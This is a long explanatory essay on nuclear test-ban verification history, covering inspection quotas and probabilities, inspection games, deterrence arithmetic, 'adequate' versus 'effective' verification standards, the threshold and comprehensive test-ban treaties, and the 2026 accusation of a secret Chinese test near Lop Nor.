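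The Chiefs understood ACDA to be willing to accept as few as five or six inspections. According to McCone's handwritten notes in *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), McNamara accepted an estimate of about 60 suspicious events a year at a meeting with Kennedy on 18 February, and thought that six, or eight to ten, inspections would be enough to "foreclose a significant test". If there were five tests among 60 natural events, six random inspections would have a 39 percent chance of reaching at least one test, and ten would have a 58 percent chance.

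The number of tests matters as much as the number of inspections. With 75 natural events and seven inspections, a single test has a 9 percent chance of being inspected, while a series of ten has a 60 percent chance of at least one inspection. If the Soviet Union had tried to hide 26 small tests in a year, the number American monitors counted in the last five months of 1962, the chance would have been 88 percent. ACDA's position relied on the higher odds of catching a series. As McCone summarized it in a paper for the meeting, a series would be detected, and anything less would not be worth much.

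A long testing program also has to escape detection every year. If a country hides five tests a year and the annual chance of proof is 20 percent, it has about an even chance of being exposed within three years. A cheater that needs only one or two important experiments is much less likely to be exposed, so ACDA's argument was weak for a country that could learn what it needed from very few tests.

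### From a visit to proof

Taylor told the same meeting that he doubted whether inspectors could find the right spot and reach a conclusion. McNamara had already separated these difficulties for his technical advisers. Colonel Smith, in *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, lists the four probabilities that McNamara wanted them to consider:

- *P1*, that the network detects the event;
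- *P2*, that the inspectors select it from all the suspicious events;
- *P3*, that the inspection area includes the test site;
- *P4*, that inspectors find the test if it is inside the area.

The chance of proving a given test is the product of all four probabilities. Smith used data from a Pentagon paper to calculate a chance of 1 in 100 with five inspections a year under fairly conservative assumptions, and 3 in 100 with six inspections under fairly liberal ones. Plausible values for a single test give a similar result. If the network detects nine tests in ten, inspectors visit 5 of 150 events, and *P3* and *P4* are each one half, the product is just under 1 percent. If Smith's figures also apply to one test, the chance of proving at least one in a series of five would be between 5 and 14 percent.

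*P3* was a weakness of ACDA's plan. The Air Force thought that a search area of 700 square kilometres would contain the true site two-thirds of the time, if well-distributed stations had located the event. ACDA's areas were only 300 to 500 square kilometres, so the Chiefs concluded that more than half of all inspections of real tests would fail because the team would be searching in the wrong place. Larger areas would have helped, but inspectors would have had more ground to search and the Soviets would have objected more.

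Nobody had a good estimate of *P4*. Fisk's panel had found it impossible to calculate, and thought it depended largely on how persistent the inspection team was. The Chiefs wanted teams that could stay for as long as six months and supply themselves. They also objected to ACDA's idea that a country could keep inspectors out of sensitive military sites, since a cheater could declare the test site sensitive. A Mr. Barber, who wrote the Pentagon paper, thought that *P4* would also depend on Soviet cooperation. He still considered six to eight inspections a year satisfactory, because "we want a few good inspections, not a lot of clumsy ones". That preference is reasonable up to a point. With 75 natural events and five tests, seven inspections that always find proof at a test site have a 37.5 percent chance of catching the cheater, while twelve that find it half the time have about a 33 percent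 chance.

### Choosing where to look

All these calculations assume that inspectors pick events at random, which no sensible inspector would do. Fisk's panel credited American intelligence with a strong ability to identify areas where tests might take place and a "poor-to-good" ability to notice preparations, though it did not expect advance warning of the time and precise place of a secret test. A tip would raise *P2*, and it would also raise *P4* by giving the team a reason to search harder.

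Suppose analysts use geography and intelligence to rule out 45 of the 75 natural events and keep all five tests on the list. Seven inspections among the remaining 35 events then have a 70 percent chance of reaching at least one test, nearly double the chance when inspections are chosen at random from the full list.

The Chiefs objected that a cheater would test in the very places the analysts had cleared. If two of the five tests are in such places, the chance of being caught falls to 52 percent. With three it is 40 percent, still slightly better than choosing at random, and with four it drops to 23 percent, which is worse than random. So the Soviet Union would have had to guess most of the American criteria correctly to benefit from them. Fisk's panel pointed out that Soviet planners would not know the precise extent of American intelligence. Inspectors could make the guess harder by occasionally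 visiting an event they thought was harmless.

Both ACDA and the Chiefs had trouble with the role of intelligence in inspections. ACDA counted on intelligence to shorten the list of suspicious events. But as the Chiefs read its draft procedure, an event's location had to be established from seismic data submitted to an international commission, so secret intelligence could not determine the area to be searched. The Chiefs refused to clear events of suspicion on "subjective criteria" but insisted on the right to request an inspection on intelligence alone. Their position is consistent if intelligence may add to the suspicion of an event but never reduce it. In that case, however, a calculation that treats every event as equally suspicious understates what the inspections they preferred would achieve.

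McCone, who knew what the CIA could do, was less hopeful. He believed the Soviets could spread a useful series of tests over several locations without danger of detection by the proposed system, military attachés or secret sources. He gave no calculation to support this judgment, but it is a reason for caution about the 70 percent figure.

### Inspection games

A cheater and the inspectors each plan around the other, so their choices can be studied with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) dates the first phase of research on such inspection problems to roughly 1961 through 1968, when it concentrated on a nuclear test ban. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air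 Force, considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items, such as seismic events.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) restates and extends Dresher's model. The smallest interesting case has two periods, one inspection and a cheater who wants to commit one violation. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period, and the cheater can see whether the inspector has already inspected. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if none occurs, and the cheater scores the opposite. The table gives the inspector's score for each combination of choices in the first period.

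| | Cheater waits | Cheater violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector uses the visit | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector saves the visit | 0 | −1 |

The top left entry is −1 because the cheater can safely violate in the second period once the inspector has used the visit. The bottom left entry is 0 because the inspector will certainly inspect in the second period, so the cheater does not violate.

Suppose the inspector uses the visit in the first period with probability *r*. The inspector's average score is *r* − (1 − *r*), or 2*r* − 1, if the cheater violates at once, and −*r* if the cheater waits. The inspector does best by making these scores equal, so that neither choice is better for the cheater, which gives *r* = 1/3. By the same reasoning, the cheater violates in the first period one time in three. The inspector's average score is then −1/3. The inspector catches a violation in one case out of nine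 and misses one in four, and no violation occurs in the remaining four.

An unused inspection therefore has value. If inspectors use up a yearly quota of seven by September, the Soviet Union can test freely until January. The earlier arithmetic ignores this problem because it treats the whole year's events as one list. The size of the penalty also matters. If a caught cheater loses ten times what a successful violation is worth, instead of the same amount, the cheater's average gain falls from one third to one twelfth.

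In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler dropped the model's assumption that one side's loss is the other's gain. Catching a violation is still a loss for the inspector, since the agreement was supposed to prevent it. Maschler also let the inspector commit in advance to a random schedule, which Avenhaus and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, describe as a form of leadership. Von Stengel shows that the would-be cheater then acts legally as long as inspections remain.

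In the two-period case, suppose that a caught violation is half as bad for the inspector as a missed one, while the cheater's payoffs stay as before. Without a commitment, the cheater violates in the first period two times out of three, and the inspector's average score is −2/3. If the inspector publicly commits to using the visit in the first period one time in three, the cheater waits, and the score improves to −1/3. (At exactly one in three, the cheater is indifferent between violating and waiting, so in practice the inspector would use a slightly higher probability.) The inspector must commit to the probabilities without revealing the dates, because a cheater who knew the dates could avoid them.

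These models are more useful for deciding how to use a quota of inspections than for deciding how large it should be. Avenhaus and colleagues note that the early studies paid less attention to measurement errors, and the small case above assumes that a visit never fails to detect a violation. In 1963, much of the argument was about whether inspectors could stand near a test site and find nothing.

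### How large the penalty must be

Deterrence also has a simpler arithmetic. Let *V* be what the cheater gains from a series of tests, *C* the cost of exposure and *s* the chance of exposure. Scientists do not forget the results of a test when inspectors discover it, so assume that the cheater keeps *V* either way. Cheating then fails to pay when

*s* × *C* > *V*.

At a 77 percent chance of exposure, the loss from being caught only has to be about 1.3 times the gain from cheating to deter a government. It has to be 2.7 times the gain at 37.5 percent, five times at 20 percent and twenty-five times at 4 percent. No particular chance of being caught is enough in itself. Five inspections could deter a government with much to lose and little to learn, while twenty might not deter one that expected a breakthrough.

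A low threshold for making accusations raises *s* but creates another problem. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, point out that a country has less reason to comply if its rival might punish it anyway. They let *x* be the chance that the inspector responds when the country cheats, and *y* the chance that the inspector leaves it alone when it complies. Score successful cheating as 1 and a false accusation as 0, with *v* for accepted compliance and *w* for cheating that the inspector challenges. The country complies when

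*x* × (1 − *w*) + *y* × *v* > 1.

If *v* is 0.7 and *w* is 0.2, an inspector who wrongly accuses a complying country 5 percent of the time needs to respond to 42 percent of violations. If the rate of false accusations rises to 20 percent, the inspector needs to respond to 55 percent of violations. An American government that treated every unexplained Soviet tremor as a violation would have caught more tests but left the Soviet Union with little reason to obey. On-site inspection was useful because it could show that a tremor was an earthquake as well as expose a test.

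### After detection

Lippitz and Strait define *x* as the chance of a response because a cheater has little reason to fear evidence that leads to no response. Fred Iklé, who later headed ACDA, had raised this problem while Washington was still arguing about detection instruments. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960) examined what might follow a detected violation: world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military steps to restore the situation that would exist without an agreement, and steps that went further. He developed the argument in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) quotes at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé argued that even a very high chance of detection will not deter a country that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

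Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget violations. The injured country might also overlook a violation to protect policies it considered more important. He thought that restoring the earlier military situation was a weak threat, which the cheater would see as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The cheater gains if the violation stays secret, and detection only returns both countries to where they would have been without a treaty. In the formula above, *C* is then close to zero, so even certain detection would not deter cheating. Iklé wanted the injured country to be visibly ready to go further, by spending more on defense and accepting the risk of a faster arms race.

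A withdrawal clause combined with readiness to resume testing is mainly a restorative threat, so Iklé's objection applies to it. But the outcome is "even" only if the cheater does not care whether the treaty survives. If Soviet leaders valued American restraint, or the savings and political benefits that Fulbright later listed, they would lose them when the United States withdrew. The cost *C* is what the treaty is worth to the cheater, so the threat does little to deter a country that signed only to gain time for its next test series.

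The threatened response also has to come quickly. In 1961 the United States resumed underground tests about two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing, but it didn't resume atmospheric tests until the following April. A cheater who expects such a delay can count on a head start. Smith thought readiness mattered so much that he preferred an unpoliced moratorium, with the laboratories prepared to test, to a poorly inspected ban that made Americans complacent.

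Withdrawal has another weakness as a response to small violations, because the United States would have to give up the whole treaty, including its limits on other countries, over a few one-kiloton explosions. Soviet leaders might doubt that a president would do it. If they expected withdrawal only half the time after proof, and the chance of proof was 20 percent, the harm to them from losing the treaty would have to be ten times the value of the tests to deter them. Roberts describes a similar problem in agreements with many members, where countries that a violation does not endanger may not help enforce them. Smaller tests lower the *V* that the expected penalty must outweigh, but they also make a response less likely.

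Evidence from an inspection could make a response to cheating easier to defend. Iklé wanted proof that the public would accept as "authoritative and impartial", and a radioactive sample collected by inspectors comes closer to that than a secret intelligence report does. A Soviet refusal to admit inspectors would also give the United States grounds to act, though less conclusive ones.

Smith noticed that the case for inspection was hard to reconcile with the other main argument for a ban. Some technical advisers claimed that secret underground tests could not alter the military balance. If they were right, he reasoned, inspections were unnecessary, and the Soviets were correct that Washington wanted them mostly for political reasons. He was not certain that the claim was true. Supporters could answer that it held for a few small tests but might fail for a long series, which a handful of inspections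 also had the best chance of exposing.

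## "Adequate" and "effective" verification as official standards

By August 1963 Rusk and the Chiefs were both judging secret Soviet tests by whether they would significantly change the military balance. This criterion became an official standard during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1969 to 1979 to limit long-range missiles and bombers. American satellites could only partly monitor these weapons, so officials needed a way to decide whether that was good enough.

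*The politics of verification*, a chapter of Allan Krass's 1985 Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) book *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, traces the phrase "adequately verifiable" to President Richard Nixon's instructions to his SALT delegation. In 1977 Congress amended the law governing the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) to require "adequate verification" of any arms control agreement. The House had proposed "effective", but the Senate thought "adequate" was less ambiguous.

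According to a 1976 ACDA publication, adequacy depended on how friendly or hostile the two countries were, how much risk a violation posed, how easily the injured country could respond, and what political benefits the treaty offered. The same monitoring network could therefore be adequate for one treaty and inadequate for another. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied an absolute capability that nobody could attain. They expressed adequacy in levels of confidence, from high to very low.

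### Brown's double bind

At Senate hearings on the SALT II treaty in July 1979, the Carter administration defended a standard under which a treaty was adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed "a significant military risk" in time for an effective response. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown argued that this left a cheater in a "double bind". Cheating small enough to stay hidden "would hardly be worth the political risks involved", he said, and anything serious enough to affect the military balance "would be detectable in sufficient time to take ...".

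The argument works only if any violation large enough to matter militarily could be detected. That was plausible for long-range missiles, because both countries already had so many that a few more would change little. It was less plausible for nuclear tests, since Fisk's panel had expected even one-kiloton tests to improve tactical weapons.

SALT also followed a version of the Chiefs' 1963 rule in choosing what to limit. Dewey (1987) points out in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that the treaties counted launchers instead of warheads. Satellites could in principle detect launchers, whereas counting warheads would have required inspections that Moscow refused. So the negotiators limited the treaties to things they could count, and then asked whether they could count them well enough.

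### Four ways to pass or fail

The 1979 definition depends on how large a violation must be to matter, how likely monitors are to find it, how soon they find it, and how long an effective response takes. A government can change whether the same instruments meet the standard by changing its assumption about any one of these.

Suppose a country secretly tests five small devices a year under a comprehensive ban, and 50 tests would give it a militarily significant advantage. It needs ten years to get there. If its rival needs two years to develop a response, monitors must discover the program within the first eight. Let *p* be the chance of discovery in any one year and *t* the number of years available. The chance of discovering the program in time is then

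1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*.

With a 20 percent chance each year, this comes to 83 percent. If the government requires at least 80 percent, the monitoring system meets that standard. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Years available | Chance of discovery in time |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 8 | 83% |
| 20 tests are enough to matter | 2 | 36% |
| The yearly chance of discovery is 10 percent | 8 | 57% |
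| Analysts need three years to be sure of what they found | 5 | 67% |
| An effective response takes six years | 4 | 59% |

Each change makes the system fail. The assumption about size matters most here, because it shortens the time available from eight years to two. To get back to 80 percent, monitors would need a yearly chance of discovery of about 55 percent. An instant response would raise the overall chance only to 59 percent.

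The 80 percent requirement is also a choice. Krass asks whether a government should demand a 90 percent chance of detecting a secret test, as a cautious monitor might, or accept about 30 percent, which might be enough to deter a violator. Every row in the table fails if the requirement for the program is 90 percent and passes if it is 30 percent.

In April 1979, after the United States lost two listening posts in Iran that it had used to follow Soviet missile tests, Brown said it would take about a year to regain the ability to verify SALT II adequately, according to a New York Times report in the CIA's files. He thought this gap was tolerable because the Soviet Union would need a "period of years" to complete anything that might violate the treaty. This reasoning applies less well to a secret nuclear test, which can give designers what they wanted in a day, although they would still need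 years to turn the result into weapons.

A large program is also easier to find because it must pass through several stages. In a paper for a mock Senate hearing, published as the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), two researchers at Ohio State University divided a new weapon's history into research, development, testing, production and deployment. They assumed that the United States could not detect the research but had an even chance of detecting each later stage. The chance of missing all four later stages would then be ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6 percent. They thought the real odds of detection were better.

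The calculation treats each stage as a separate chance of detection, so it is too optimistic if one blind spot hides several stages. It also applies best to large new systems. A country that secretly builds more of a missile it has already tested can skip development and testing, which raises its chance of escaping detection to 25 percent. A better warhead inside an existing missile or artillery shell would be even harder for satellites to notice, even after deployment.

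### What "effective" added

President Ronald Reagan's administration took office in 1981 and replaced "adequate" with "effective", the word the Senate had rejected in 1977. Eugene Rostow, its first ACDA director, said that American negotiators would no longer confine themselves to what satellites and other national instruments could detect. They would first decide which limits were strategically significant and then work out how to verify them, which reversed the order SALT had followed.

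Rostow also wanted verification to "limit the likelihood of ambiguous situations developing", besides revealing real threats in time. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, another chapter of Krass's book, discusses a SALT II rule that illustrates the problem. The rule covered telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits by radio during a test flight. Each country could encrypt its telemetry unless doing so impeded verification of the treaty, but the text gave no clear way to tell when it did. The Soviet Union encrypted more and more of its telemetry, and in January 1984 Reagan accused it of a violation.

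Dewey calls "effective" the "more stringent" standard and says it emphasized on-site inspection. The first treaty to meet it was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987 to eliminate their ground-based missiles of intermediate and shorter range. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* quotes the definition Paul Nitze gave at the Senate hearings in 1988. If the other side exceeded the treaty's limits in any "militarily significant way", the United States should be able to detect it "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit".

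This is nearly the 1979 definition, with the same four parts, and neither version gives a number for any of them. Nitze adds that the response should deny the cheater its gain, which Iklé had considered a weak threat. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* similarly describes detecting militarily significant violations in time, and says that Reagan meant this when he called for effective verification.

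Nitze and William Colby, a former CIA director, both in effect repeated Brown's double bind. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* reports that Nitze told the Senate inspectors could not be sure of finding every missile: "no verification regime could provide such assurance". He argued that the Soviet Union could keep a militarily significant secret force only "at great cost and risk", and that without flight tests it would gradually lose confidence in the missiles. Colby made the same distinction, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988), saying that the Soviets could hide "several weapons" but not "an effective military force".

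The administration also relaxed its inspection demands while keeping the same name for its standard. Dewey reports that on 24 August 1987 it gave up its demand for continuous monitoring of the facilities where each country produced, assembled, repaired and stored the missiles. It also proposed short-notice inspections at only a few declared sites instead of at every facility. The final treaty's verification measures still went much further than SALT's, and American inspectors set up a permanent post at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, where they could X-ray missiles leaving the plant.

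Even so, they missed some SS-23 missiles, a type that the INF Treaty banned. The United States learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had them only in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying SS-23s. There were 72 in all, compared with the 1,846 missiles that the Soviet Union destroyed under the treaty. Moscow said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect. Washington concluded that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the rules for eliminating the missiles' re-entry vehicles. Hafemeister, a former Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff member, calls the case confusing, because the United States had a similar arrangement with West Germany over Pershing missiles and had not raised the subject in the negotiations.

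Under Nitze's definition, a monitoring system can miss 72 missiles and still be effective if 72 missiles do not matter militarily. In practice, "effective" verification had to meet the same test as "adequate" verification, but with more inspection. Nitze's definition supports Krass's earlier view, from 1985, that the change of words was "little more than a semantic and symbolic device."

Secretary of State James Baker expanded the standard further in 1992, at the hearings on START I, a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons. He repeated Nitze's definition and added that monitors should be able to "detect patterns of marginal violations" even when these posed no immediate risk to American security. This still allowed for missing a single small breach. For a test ban, the standard would require monitors to catch a country that regularly ran small tests, even if no one could show that the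 tests improved its arsenal.

### The case against "significance"

Baker's addition answered critics who had argued since SALT that a small violation mattered for what it revealed about the other government as well as for its military effect. They also argued that a country that tolerates minor breaches will have less credibility when it objects to major ones. In 1978 the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* added that the ambiguities in the SALT agreements were deliberate and protected weapons that the Soviet Union was developing or would soon test, so a minor dispute over wording could be an early sign of a new missile.

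Small breaches also matter because they may indicate others that went undetected. If monitors find only one violation in five, each one they find suggests that the country has committed about five. This inference holds only if the breaches are of the same kind. For example, when a missile launcher was briefly parked outside the permitted area under the INF Treaty, it did not necessarily mean that four others were hidden.

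The radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia is a harder case. The 1972 treaty on missile defenses allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar deep inside could help guide interceptors. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood about 465 miles from the nearest border and faced inward across more than 2,000 miles of Soviet territory. Dewey says American intelligence took about 18 months to notice it because nobody knew to look there, and he lists it among the most serious violations. Hafemeister agrees that it was a clear violation but says it was not militarily significant for shooting down American missiles. A better satellite could not have settled their disagreement about the violation's military significance.

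The critics' most damaging point is that "significance" gives governments an excuse not to act, because an administration that has staked its reputation on a treaty also decides whether a breach is serious enough to act on. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* accuses both the Nixon and Carter administrations of misleading Congress about Soviet compliance. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* argues that the United States had not reacted effectively to violations since 1961, and calls for penalties to be written into the treaty or imposed by the Senate. If the critics are right, Brown's standard fails at its last part, because having time to respond is of little use if the government will not respond.

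The Senate tried to make the executive branch explain what it meant by military significance. When it approved START I, it required the president to compare the military significance of Soviet violations with that of Soviet compliance under five agreements. By Hafemeister's count, the resulting report of March 1993 spent four pages on INF Treaty violations and a fifth of a page on the comparison, which amounted to one sentence saying that the treaty had on balance strengthened Western security. The executive branch also removed the words "Military Significance" from the report's title. Officials can easily abuse a standard that depends on this judgment if they never have to explain how they reach it.

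### The alternative offered

A stricter standard can also make agreement impossible. Drawing on an earlier analysis, Krass divides American opinion into three schools. The "substantive" school cares about violations that change the military balance, while the "legalistic" school cares about every violation. The "metaphysical" school presumes that the Soviet Union is cheating and wants proof that it is not. Krass quotes this school's so-called theorem: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden."

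The sentence is true by definition, so no evidence can count against it. The Chiefs' suspicions about small Soviet tests had been hard to answer for the same reason. Krass replies that monitors can in principle prove a violation but can never prove that no violation exists. A treaty that required proof of full compliance would therefore always fail. He adds that even a milder rule, allowing only agreements that governments can verify without ambiguity, would exclude bans on chemical weapons and on all nuclear tests.

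The legalistic school avoids this problem, but monitors who must find every minor breach will raise more false alarms, and each alarm puts some strain on the treaty. Krass also finds the school inconsistent because it compares a treaty to a contract but presumes guilt, while a court would require proof. Still, his objections to the legalistic school are weaker than those to the metaphysical one. Baker's standard shows that a government can watch for patterns of small violations without claiming to catch each one.

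At the 1979 hearings, a senator told Brown that the word "adequately" bothered him, and asked how Mrs Brown would feel if her husband said he had been adequately faithful. Brown answered that "it would depend upon the alternative offered". Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, had made the same point about alternatives in November 1977, in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978). He said the choice was between a good agreement and none, and that senators should not measure SALT against an ideal treaty that nobody could negotiate.

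Monitoring might be worse without a treaty. SALT II restricted concealment, and an administration statement published by the American Presidency Project (1979) cites a Senate committee's finding that without the treaty the Soviets would be free to hide more. A network that seems weak for verifying a treaty may still detect more than it would without the treaty.

This reply is a good reason to reject the demand for perfection, but it does not show that every imperfect treaty is worth having. Someone still has to decide how much hidden progress to tolerate.

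Krass traces that decision to beliefs about what nuclear weapons are for. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation at SALT I, thought their prime purpose was to deter the other side from using its own. On this view, a country that can always retaliate can tolerate fairly large changes in the balance and so accept looser monitoring. Nitze had opposed this view at the SALT II hearings, nine years before he gave his own definition of effective verification. He said that if only a threat to the minimum deterrent counted as significant, then none of SALT II's limits were significant, because they could leave the Soviet Union superior without taking that deterrent away. People who believe that a lead in weapons gives a country political power will call much smaller violations significant.

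Krass concludes in the SIPRI book that there are "no general answers" to how much verification is enough. Technical evidence can narrow the options, but governments have to choose among them by negotiation, treaty by treaty. Krass prefers the substantive school because it makes governments argue openly about military strategy instead of hiding that argument in disputes about instruments.

A 1984 proposal to end the production of nuclear explosive material shows how hard it is to win such an argument in public. Von Hippel and Levi suggested that a ban would be adequately verifiable if monitors could detect, with reasonable probability, secret production equal to more than 10 percent of the American stockpile over ten years. That limit is cautious relative to the existing arsenals, but 1 percent of the stockpile a year meant about a tonne of plutonium or 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium,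 enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown commented that "the political problem is the real one", because a president who called this adequate would probably be on the front page of the New York Times. Krass pointed out that a cheater would also have to turn the material into weapons and secretly provide missiles or aircraft to carry them, but he expected the public debate to ignore those qualifications.

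## Later disputes over small tests, from 1974 to the Lop Nor allegation

In July 1963 the Joint Chiefs warned that yield limits would lead to "endless argument". In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground tests above 150 kt, and the limit did lead to argument. Distant stations could easily detect a test of that size, but they could not measure its yield very accurately.

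### The 150-kiloton limit

The two governments said in 1976 that they would observe the limit while the treaty awaited ratification. American analysts had to estimate Soviet yields from seismic magnitudes, and they usually put the uncertainty at a factor of two. An explosion of 150 kt might therefore look like anything from 75 to 300 kt.

Suppose that 95 percent of estimates fall within a factor of two of the true yield, and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A lawful test of 120 kt then has about a 26 percent chance of appearing to break the limit, and a lawful test of 100 kt has a 13 percent chance. A 200-kt test has a 21 percent chance of appearing legal. If the Soviet Union conducted ten 120-kt tests a year, on average two or three of them would look like violations to American analysts.

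The negotiators had allowed for some of this. Designers cannot predict yields exactly, so the two governments agreed not to treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations. This allowance was already close to the "adequate" standard.

A second error came from the difference between the rock in Nevada and in eastern Kazakhstan. It was more serious because it inflated the estimated yield of every Soviet test. With the National Research Council's constants for the two sites, a 150-kt explosion in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that magnitude would estimate a yield of about 510 kt. Random errors average out over many tests, but this one would have made a country that tested right up to the limit appear to exceed it repeatedly.

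American analysts corrected for the difference, but for years they corrected too little. In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit, while acknowledging that the evidence was ambiguous. Two years later the CIA changed its method and lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by roughly a fifth. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with compliance. As with the overestimate of small Soviet earthquakes in 1959, a technical mistake had made the Soviet Union seem less trustworthy than the evidence justified.

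The treaty's remedy was for the two countries to exchange geological data and the yields of past explosions, so that each could calibrate its formula for the other's test sites. But the exchange would happen only after ratification, and the Reagan administration did not want to ratify the treaty until it could verify it better.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was a way around this problem. Soviet scientists took their instruments to Nevada for an explosion on 17 August, and American scientists took theirs to the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan for one on 14 September. Each team ran a cable down a hole close to the device. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and the team could estimate the explosion's yield from the wave's speed. The Americans claimed an uncertainty of about 30 percent for this method. On the same assumptions as before, that would reduce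 the chance of a false alarm about a 120-kt test from 26 percent to 5 percent. The experiment also gave American seismologists an on-site measurement of a Soviet explosion's yield, which they could use to check their seismic estimates.

A new protocol in 1990 allowed on-site measurement of planned tests above 50 kt, and the treaty came into force that December. The Soviet Union had conducted its last test seven weeks earlier.

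*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, estimates that each country conducted some 300 underground tests between the treaty's signing and its entry into force. An extra 50 kt in a few of them would hardly have changed the military balance, so Reagan's charge mattered much more to people who cared about every breach than to those who asked about military significance. How much error monitors could tolerate also depended on the limit. At 150 kt, a factor-of-two error in estimating yield could mean confusing a large legal test with a slightly larger illegal one, whereas under a comprehensive ban monitors would need to know whether there had been a nuclear explosion at all.

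### The Senate rejects a comprehensive ban

President Jimmy Carter reopened negotiations on a comprehensive ban in 1977. The Joint Chiefs objected that Soviet designers could gain from small hidden tests and that American weapons would become less reliable without testing. The directors of the two weapons laboratories also raised the reliability concern with Carter in person. He had wanted a permanent ban, but in 1978 he reduced the proposed length to five years and then to three. The negotiations ended without a treaty.

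By the time the Senate debated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had switched to supporting a comprehensive ban. Their chairman, General Henry Shelton, backed ratification as long as the government kept up safeguards, including strong laboratories and the ability to resume testing. The Chiefs had set much the same conditions for the 1963 treaty, but now accepted them for a ban that included underground tests.

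Opponents thought the treaty forbade much more than anyone could detect. It banned nuclear explosions of any size, while the international network was meant to identify those of about a kiloton. They argued that Russia or China could test below that level, or somewhat above it in a cavity, while the United States complied. Their case gained support from press reports that the CIA could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance. The Joint Chiefs had reasoned similarly in 1963, but the treaty would have required the United States to give up less in 1999, because it already had the results of more than 1,000 tests and had voluntarily stopped testing seven years earlier.

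William Cohen, the secretary of defense, answered by applying the standard of military significance. He told senators that the United States would be able to detect testing at the yields and in the numbers needed to undermine its deterrent. His answer left open whether an undetected test could produce a useful battlefield weapon, the question that had divided Fisk's panel.

Richard Lugar, a Republican who had supported earlier arms treaties, worried more about enforcement. He thought the treaty gave other countries little reason to stop testing, because punishing a violator would require persuading many governments to act. A better seismic network would not have solved this problem, which Iklé had also raised.

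The Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty. SWP also lists doubts about the safety and reliability of American weapons among the reasons, so the vote was not a judgment on small tests alone. The treaty is still not in force. Nine of the 44 countries whose ratification it requires have yet to ratify, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organization in Vienna that runs the monitoring network. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

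### A tremor near Lop Nor

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a conference in Geneva that China had secretly tested nuclear devices. "China conducted one such yield-producing nuclear test on June 22 of 2020," he said, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. He also said that China was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and used decoupling to hide its activities.

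American officials had been hinting at this since 2019, when the State Department reported that China had "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments the year before. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls DiNanno's speech the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the 1996 treaty. In response, the Chinese foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for resuming American tests.

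On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented the evidence. He said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from the direction of Lop Nor (also spelled Lop Nur), the Chinese test site about 450 miles away. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He would not estimate its yield or say whether the government had other intelligence.

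On the day of DiNanno's speech, the CTBTO said its network had recorded nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on 22 June 2020. Eleven days later, it reported "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", at 9:18 UTC on 22 June 2020. The two statements are compatible because the network detected the events but could not identify them. The CTBTO explained that it can currently identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, that these events were far smaller, and that the data alone are not enough to determine their cause with confidence.

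SWP argues that the second signal, twelve seconds after the first, came from a cavity collapsing after the explosion, and that neither a natural earthquake nor a typical mining blast would produce such a pair. Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* also mentions a collapse, but adds that closely spaced jolts can be earthquakes.

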